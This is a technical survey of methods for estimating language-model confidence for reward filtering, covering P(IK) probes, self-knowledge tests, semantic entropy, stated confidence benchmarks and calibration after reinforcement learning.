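In reinforcement learning, P(IK) can't rank the answers within a GRPO group, because every answer to a prompt gets the same P(IK), but it can predict whether the group will be informative. If all $k$ answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the group average and the policy learns nothing. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens with probability $\mu^k + (1-\mu)^k$, where $\mu$ is the probability that an answer is correct. For groups of four, that is 21% of the time when $\mu$ is 2/3 and 92% of the time when $\mu$ is 0.02.

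Yang and colleagues also tested predictions of whether at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\mu$, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. On MATH-500, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the expected accuracy of Qwen3-8B. Its predictions for 64 attempts had a mean squared error of 0.013. Predicting from whether one sampled answer was right gave an error of 0.154, because a single success or failure is weak evidence about the other 63 attempts.

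### Transfer to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada's missing words, and Python functions from GitHub. This training included no GSM8K math problems. The table compares the two versions on each task.

| Test task | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
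|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For these figures, a question counted as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were correct. On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was generally higher for known questions than for unknown ones, and it was well calibrated. Training on three additional tasks barely changed either result.

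Ranking carried over to new tasks much better than calibration did. The version trained on trivia was excellent at telling easy from hard arithmetic, but its Brier score there was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On Lambada, it gave low scores to almost everything, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

GSM8K is the fairest test of the broader training, and the AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752. However, the model went from being mostly underconfident about these problems after training on trivia to being overconfident after training on four tasks. A fixed confidence cut-off chosen on one set of tasks would therefore let through too little or too much on another.

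Larger models transferred better, at least among the four sizes in the study. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and looked for a direction in the activations at the last token of the question. If $m_1$ is the average activation for questions the model goes on to answer correctly and $m_0$ is the average for the rest, the score for a new activation $h$ is

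$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-m)^\top (m_1 - m_0)}{\lVert m_1 - m_0 \rVert}, \qquad m = \frac{m_0+m_1}{2}$$

This score measures how far the activation lies towards the "correct" side. It can rank questions, but it isn't a probability, so it needs further calibration before it can serve as a confidence. The method also needs little data, since 160 TriviaQA questions gave robust results and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

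For comparison, Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on only a numerical summary of each question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA itself, one of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe. On other kinds of factual question, the probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 0.10 to 0.22 for birth years, 0.05 to 0.18 for the countries of cities, and 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals. The probe also transferred to simple sums, but on GSM8K no method did much better than chance.

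Both studies found that training on trivia carries over to simple arithmetic much better than to word problems. One likely reason is that success on a word problem depends on steps the model has yet to write. When a model answers from memory, its success depends more on what is already present at the end of the question.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) is less encouraging about transfer in general. It compares several trained uncertainty probes on data unlike their training data. With one exception, none beat an untrained baseline computed from the model's output probabilities. That baseline is worth including in the comparison when training a probe for a filter, since it takes almost no extra computation.

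### Articles and hints

P(IK) also rises when the prompt includes relevant information, although Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on questions without added context. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model gave 18%, but it gave 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

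Hints for GSM8K problems gave a more demanding test because some were wrong. Good hints were worked solutions cut off at different points. Bad hints were the model's own failed attempts at the same problem. Irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems.

P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of a good hint, and rose more steadily in the version trained on four tasks. Bad hints led to lower P(IK) than good ones but still partly misled the model. Irrelevant hints reduced P(IK). The model was therefore not simply reacting to extra text or recalling how hard each question is.

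The bad-hint results are a concern for reward filtering, since a judge's confidence may also rise when it reads a faulty solution. The article test is more encouraging because it suggests that a trained confidence could reflect how useful a reference document is. Both tests measured changes in P(IK) but not whether accuracy changed by the same amount, so they provide little evidence about calibration.

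### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict which questions it can answer without knowing anything about itself. Obscure questions are hard for most models, so a model that recognizes obscurity will often be right about whether it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own work and tried to distinguish self-knowledge from the ability to recognize questions that are hard for most models.

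The researchers took two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A had been trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) using its own TriviaQA results, then looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

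| Test questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A correct | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B correct | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. If both had learned the same general sense of difficulty, they would have given the higher score to the same set of questions. The differences are only 0.055 and 0.068, a small fraction of what a model with full knowledge of its own abilities would show.

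Even this doesn't require introspection. Model A's training data recorded A's successes, so A could have learned which topics it does well on. The researchers therefore trained both models on A's record and, separately, both on B's record, and measured the AUROC.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

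Model B predicted its own results better than model A did, but A was no better than B at predicting A's results. Kadavath and colleagues called this mixed but encouraging. B may have been the better predictor overall, with each model also having a small advantage on its own results. The two effects would cancel out on A's results and add up on B's.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

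Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten open models on five datasets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and arithmetic problems each provided two datasets, one with four options per question and one with ten. The fifth dataset was MedMCQA.

The researchers split the data by topic, testing the models on ophthalmology, physiology and skin after training them on other medical subjects. The models had to give their confidence before answering and could not reason in writing. Because the questions were multiple choice, the researchers could use the probability a model gave the correct option as its accuracy on that question, instead of drawing 30 samples.

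They also computed output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's answers are on one option. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$, it is

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 as the capital of Australia and gives Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. If the 0.97 were on Canberra, the accuracy would be 0.97 but the consistency would still be 0.88, so a confidence that follows consistency would be the same in both cases.

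Before training, the models stated their confidence as a percentage, and its average correlation with accuracy was 0.04. Yax and colleagues then added a linear probe and a small set of adjustable weights to each model and trained these, leaving the original weights fixed. The correlation on the test topics rose to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset.

The first figure is based on a percentage the model stated, and the second on a probe's output. An untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers, so there was no direct "before" measurement. Some of the improvement may come from reading the activations instead of asking for a percentage. The training also left the network unable to answer questions with the added weights on, so a pipeline would have to switch them off before answering.

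The trained confidence had a systematic error that the 0.73 does not show. On MedMCQA, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with its consistency. Its confidence was about right for questions it reliably answered correctly, but far too high for many it reliably answered incorrectly. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option.

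On arithmetic, the same model showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is probably because the arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions. The model was tested on multiplication by a one-digit number, and its training data included one-digit addition and subtraction as well as harder multiplication.

To check this, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on all five datasets. The researchers then used numerical summaries of the text to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer confidence was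 to consistency relative to accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The models also learned the two signals at different times. The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed about level. In science and medicine, the models' predictions later tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test topics.

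A probe at the end of the network is close to the output probabilities and might simply copy their spread. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the confidence still followed consistency. The closer match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge and the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge. Consistency reflects the model's current state and is available for any question. The accuracy signal resembles what an outside observer could learn from the model's past results, so it is limited to the kinds of questions those results cover. A false belief and a true one can produce the same internal state if the model holds them equally firmly, so a filter that relies on consistency will tend to keep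 firmly held errors.

Training a probe may be unnecessary for multiple-choice questions. On unfamiliar topics, the probe mostly approximates the model's consistency, which can be computed exactly from the option probabilities without any training. For open-ended answers, measuring consistency takes many samples, so a probe that predicts it from the question alone could save a good deal of computation.

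The study did not test open-ended answers, and it excluded written reasoning. Yax and colleagues describe their models as having 3 to 9 billion parameters, although their list includes phi-4, which has 14 billion. All the models were compressed to 4-bit precision. Larger models, or models that reason before giving a confidence estimate, may behave differently.

### Can another model make the prediction just as well?

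If a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness, it should predict that correctness better than an equally capable model with the same training data. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on MMLU. In the version closest to P(IK), the predictor saw a question but no answer. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2%.

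A single comparison like this mixes self-knowledge with general ability, since a model that is better at prediction overall may predict another model's results better than that model does. Averaging the two models' leads removes most of this problem, where a model's lead is its AUROC on its own results minus the other model's AUROC on the same results. The table below does this for Kadavath and colleagues' two models and for three pairs from Xiao and colleagues.

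| Pair of models | First model's lead | Second model's lead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (12 billion parameters) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | −0.006 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

All four averages are positive but tiny. With Xiao and colleagues' roughly 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC is uncertain by about 0.01, so sampling noise could explain much of these averages. The choice of predictor matters more than whether it is predicting its own results. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether their answers are correct.

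Other models predict a model's correctness even better when they can see its answer. Given Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger of the two large models on MMLU, predicted their correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. In a test without training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models in the group, and its AUROC was lowest on its own answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests can hide real self-knowledge. The models in their study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. If an outside model's activations contain a signal about that model's own success, the signal will usually predict the other model's success too.

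One study trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. On questions where the two models' results differed, the target's own activations were better for factual questions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but gave no advantage for math.

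The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory, which differs from model to model. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on the problem than on the model, so an outsider can assess it equally well.

Testing only on disputed questions puts the outside model at a disadvantage. On these questions, it is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any signal about its own success predicts the opposite of the target's result. The result is still evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, because otherwise there would be no such signal to throw off the probe's predictions. But the size of the advantage on these questions overstates its value in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which questions are disputed.

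The lead on disputed questions is also small. It was between 0.015 and 0.034 for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another factual dataset, when the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the comparison. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which implies that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. Probes this weak are not useful for filtering, even on the questions where self-knowledge should help most.

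Research is divided on whether models can predict their own behavior, as opposed to their correctness. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behavior and asked them to predict more of it. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their later behavior, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same record.

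*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. A model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how a model could have this kind of advantage without any knowledge about itself. The model may work out internally what it would answer, then report a property of that answer. A P(IK) probe could detect output consistency in a similar way, since the activations already contain the spread of likely answers.

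The lack of privileged knowledge is partly an advantage for reward filtering, because the confidence estimate can come from a model other than the judge. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on eight models' past answers, each marked right or wrong, to predict whether new answers were correct. On MMLU, its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors trained on a single model's record. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835.

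When applied to TriviaQA, this MMLU-trained predictor ranked questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. If a judge's past verdicts have been checked against trusted labels, a second model could similarly learn where that judge tends to go wrong.

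## Choosing between token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence

P(True) requires a second prompt, and P(IK) requires training data. Developers also estimate confidence in three other ways. They read the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, sample several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. These three estimates can differ widely for the same answer.

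### Three formulas

The probability of a whole answer $s$ with $N$ tokens is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers have small products, so a common correction takes the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)^{1/N}$$

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway, but some commercial providers hide them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that length normalization, which averages log-probability over an answer's tokens, has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which may be false for trivia questions, where the expected answer is short.

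Repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers. If $n_m$ of $k$ samples have the meaning $m$, the agreement for that meaning is

$$c_{\text{agree}}(m) = \frac{n_m}{k}$$

Semantic entropy summarizes the same groups in one number for the whole question. With $p_m$ as the probability of meaning $m$, it is

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

Semantic entropy is zero if every sample means the same thing and rises as the samples spread over more meanings. The simplest estimate of $p_m$ is $n_m/k$. Like P(IK), semantic entropy can't rank the answers within a GRPO group, while agreement can.

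For stated confidence, the model writes a number $c$ after its answer $a$ and any reasoning $r$. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this as a draw from the model's own distribution:

$$c \sim \pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$$

Asking for a stated confidence works with any model and adds only a few tokens. However, the model generates the number as text, so the number can reflect habits of phrasing as well as the model's chance of being right.

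### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the invented question "Who designed the Port Ellery lighthouse?" ten times at a temperature of 1, and states its confidence each time. For simplicity, each word is one token, the first word of an answer determines the rest, and the share of samples giving each answer exactly matches the model's probability for it.

| Answer | Samples | Probability of the text | Length-normalized probability | Agreement | Average stated confidence |
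|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| It was Anna Reed | 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| The architect Anna Reed | 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Thomas Hale | 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Clara Voss | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The most probable text is "Thomas Hale", although the model names Reed twice as often. The probability of a text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. For "Anna Reed", this is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Hale has only one wording, so "Thomas Hale" has the full 0.3.

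Normalizing for length makes this worse. "It was Anna Reed" now scores 0.67 and "Anna Reed" scores 0.45, with "Thomas Hale" in between. The extra words are certain once the sentence has started, so they raise the average but add no information about the lighthouse.

Entropy splits the same way. With natural logarithms, the entropy over the five texts is 1.56. The semantic entropy over the three people is 0.90, and the remaining 0.66 is uncertainty about how to phrase "Anna Reed".

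Agreement gives Reed 0.6. Ten samples make this a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15.

We can tell that the stated confidences are too high without knowing who designed the lighthouse. They add up to 8.9 expected correct answers out of ten, but at most six can be right if there was only one designer.

None of this shows that Reed is correct. If the designer was Hale, choosing by agreement gives the wrong answer, and choosing by raw text probability gives the right one by accident.

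### Grouping answers by meaning

When answers are longer than a name, a program needs a rule for deciding whether two of them match. Kuhn and colleagues grouped two answers together if each implied the other, as judged by a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the classifier the question along with each answer, since "Paris" on its own doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris". Its accuracy against hand labels was 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages.

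Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons. In practice there are fewer, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Generating the answers takes most of the compute, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

The result depends on the details of the calculation. Their published estimator averages $-\log p_m$ over the groups, so a stray answer counts as much as a common one. For the lighthouse this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. Other versions, such as the one in *Semantic Energy* (2025), use the probabilities of the sampled texts, scaled to sum to one. When texts repeat, this counts frequency twice, because a more probable text gets a larger weight and also appears more often in the sample. Reed's share would then be 0.55 and Hale's 0.41.

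Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Near zero, all ten answers would be "Thomas Hale", because "Thomas" is the most probable first word, and agreement would be 1. An agreement cut-off therefore only makes sense at the temperature it was chosen for.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy predicted the accuracy of OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, better than ordinary entropy, length-normalized entropy or P(True). Its lead grew with model size. However, OPT dates from 2022, and P(True) results vary widely across newer models, so this ranking may no longer hold.

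Some versions of semantic entropy need less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, which avoids the repeated sampling. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still samples, but groups the answers by the distance between numerical summaries of their text, so it needs no classifier to compare them.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain that their method is meant to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample would probably be different. It therefore misses errors that the model makes every time.

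### After a chain of reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose 60% of a model's chains for a math problem arrive at 48 and the other 40% at 54. By the time the model writes "The answer is", the chain already contains the result, and the model copies it with a probability of, say, 0.99. Both answers then look equally certain. The probability that would be useful as a confidence averages over the chains the model might have written:

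$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

For 48, this is about 0.6. The final answer's token probability is only the last factor, for the one chain that was sampled.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, make this argument and use the length-normalized probability of the whole response instead. This measure includes the reasoning, but it can dilute the important step. If every token in a 400-token solution has a probability of 0.98, lowering one decisive token's probability to 0.5 reduces the measure only from 0.98 to 0.978. A choice of wording, such as "so" or "therefore", can affect the measure as much as the choice between adding and multiplying. The paper doesn't test which of the two measures better predicts whether an answer is correct.

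Repeated sampling deals with this more directly, since every sample has its own chain and the share ending in 48 estimates the sum above. Final answers in math are also easy to match across samples. However, ten samples require generating ten full chains. Stated confidence takes much less compute, but it depends on the same single chain as the final token, so a persuasive mistake in that chain can produce a wrong answer and also raise the stated confidence in it.

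### How well the leading models of 2026 state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% would give 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

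One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. But a Brier score depends partly on accuracy, and the volunteer was less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by reporting a confidence of 0.827 every time. Its actual confidences lowered that by 0.04. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which would give 0.208 with a constant confidence of 0.705, and the volunteer's actual confidences lowered that by 0.10. The volunteer's confidence therefore carried more information than Gemini's about which answers were right.

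On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to report 25% confidence but were right far more often. This low confidence was reasonable, and the answer options may have contained clues to the correct answers.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models as financial analysts. Each model answered 41 questions three times, using a folder of documents and reporting its confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held either only the relevant files or those files mixed with irrelevant ones. Most of the models also took an easier quiz about reading charts. The table shows results for two of the models when the folder held only the relevant files.

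| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents | 91.8% | 89.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but on the documents it stated about the same confidence and was right much less often. Fable 5's average stated confidence is closer to its accuracy on the documents, although it too was slightly more confident on the harder task. A good calibration result on one task may therefore mean only that the confidence a model usually states happened to match its accuracy on that task.

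The models differ more on the document task. Sánchez groups the answers into four confidence ranges, from which one can calculate an ECE of 0.045 for Fable 5 and 0.156 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If answers in the same range count as ties, the models' AUROCs are 0.72 and 0.50, respectively. All 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were in the top range, so a cut-off at 90 would have removed none of them. With the relevant files buried, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.57. The ranges are broad, so the exact confidence values might rank the answers somewhat better.

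The grading makes the models look more overconfident than they were. An audit found that the grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of roughly 1,470 verdicts, all from wrong to right. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. The sample is also small, since three attempts at one question are not independent.

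The best evidence on the newest models is about when they decline to answer, a cruder form of stated confidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining.

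Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or partly answered. For Fable 5.2 that is roughly 12 in 21, or 57%.

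Two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 4%, so they were wrong on at most 4% of all questions. They also got fewer right. Their net scores were below Fable 5.2's, so at that hallucination rate their accuracy was at most about 66%. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

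The scoring rule affects which behavior looks best. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, giving it changes the expected net score by $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, so a model should answer whenever $q$ is above 0.5. On average, ten answers with a probability of 0.6 would add two points and produce four errors. Fable 5.2's wrong answers may include many that were worth giving under this rule. Someone filtering rewards may consider a wrong judgement much worse than a missing one, and would then prefer Gemini's caution.

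A model's willingness to answer can also change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. A pipeline that uses "I don't know" to detect doubt would therefore need retesting after such an update, even if the model's overall score has barely changed.

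### Quality without a correct answer

A request for advice or a story has no answer key, so a model can't estimate its probability of being correct. It can instead predict the score a judge will give its answer. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. After seeing a few examples, the model wrote an answer and then rated it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4, the judge, rated the same answer without seeing the model's ratings.

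The paper measures how close the two sets of ratings are with the formula

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. The paper calls this "calibration", but it measures closeness to a judge's scores instead of agreement between confidence and frequency. Before any training, the model scored 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, which corresponds to an error of about 1.8 points per rating. On three other benchmarks it scored between 0.50 and 0.70.

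The paper takes this as evidence that base models can already judge their own work. The results are well above random guessing, but a constant guess would be a tougher comparison. If most of the judge's ratings are close together, a model could come close to them by always predicting the average, without telling good answers from bad ones. A rank correlation within each attribute would show whether the model can tell them apart. In one example, the untrained model wrongly called the AK-47 a bullpup rifle and rated its answer 8 for correctness, while the judge rated it 1.

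The training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases:

1. In the reinforcement learning phase, the reward is 70% answer quality, taken from the judge's ratings, and 30% closeness between the predicted and actual ratings.
2. The second phase replaces the model's predictions with the judge's ratings and trains the model on those five numbers only. It selects examples from across the whole range of ratings, so that the model also learns to predict rare high and low ones.

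After 15 rounds, closeness rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on HelpSteer2 and from 0.50 to 0.61 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 prompts, reached 0.68 and 0.54. Closeness also improved with two judges not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it rose from 0.43 to 0.56 on WildBench. The trained model also predicted very high and very low ratings better than the original, which it could not have done by always guessing the same rating.

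The judge had to rate about 19,200 answers, although the method used only 160 different prompts. The model went through the set 15 times and wrote eight answers to each prompt on every pass.

Training on the ratings alone also seems to have made the answers worse. In a version without reinforcement learning, closeness on WildBench still rose to 0.60, but answer quality fell from 0.56 to 0.46. The training signal came only from the rating tokens, but the same parameters also produce the answers. Someone who wants only the predicted ratings could avoid this by training a separate copy of the model.

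A predicted rating estimates the reward but doesn't show how uncertain the model is, since a model can be sure that an answer deserves a 2. The probabilities the model assigns to the ten possible digits may be more useful, because a wide spread would indicate uncertainty about the rating. Zhang, Shan and colleagues don't test that use. All their judges were language models, so agreement with human readers remains unknown, and each result comes from a single training run.

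### Which measure suits which task

| Task | Measure to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a lettered option, without written reasoning | Probability of the option's token | Requires access to token probabilities |
| Short factual answers | Agreement or semantic entropy | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Math and other problems solved by written reasoning | Share of samples with the same final answer | Requires many full chains of reasoning |
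| A single call to a commercial model | Stated confidence, checked on labelled examples | May barely vary between right and wrong answers |
| Advice, stories and other open-ended answers | Predicted ratings from a judge | Inherits the judge's biases |

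## How later training distorts confidence, and how to repair it

A model trained only to predict text can have well-calibrated probabilities, at least when it chooses among lettered options. Further training to follow instructions and earn rewards tends to make its confidence less reliable. The judge in a reward pipeline has usually had this further training, so anyone who filters on its confidence has to deal with the distortion first.

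### Why rewards make a model overconfident

Suppose that the answer to one kind of yes-or-no question is "yes" 60% of the time, and nothing in the question helps the model tell the cases apart. Let $\pi$ be the probability the model gives to "yes". If it learns by imitating correct answers, the average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln \pi - 0.4 \ln(1-\pi)$$

which is smallest at $\pi = 0.6$, so the model's probability matches the frequency. If the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

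$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi$$

which is largest at $\pi = 1$. The best policy always answers "yes". It is right 60% of the time, but its token probability is 100%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the general argument in *Know When You're Wrong*: an option with even a slight advantage gains probability with every update, until the model is almost certain of it.

A right-or-wrong reward also favors guessing. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. If the model also states a confidence, the reward doesn't train that number to be accurate, because the reward depends only on the answer.

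In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a reward of this kind on HotpotQA questions, each with paragraphs to read. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers asked the trained model for its confidence, the ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and the AUROC was 0.50. An equally accurate model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same two figures.

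The original model had a higher ECE, 0.53, because it was nearly as confident but much less accurate. Calibration error can therefore fall during training even though the model's confidence loses what little information it had about which answers are correct.

### Undoing the sharpening with a temperature

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on one of their models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made it more helpful and harmless, and found its probabilities very poorly calibrated. Using the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. For a choice between two options, that temperature divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.9 becomes 0.71.

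A simple model suggests why a single number can undo so much. During RLHF, developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, with a weight $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is calibrated and gives "yes" a probability $p$. With a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy has

$$\text{new log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

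With $\beta = 1/3$, original probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.73, 0.89 and 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 then lowers them to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.86, which nearly restores the first two but leaves the highest slightly too low. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence, so the sharpening is stronger. This is only a rough picture, because real RLHF rewards what people prefer and not correctness alone.

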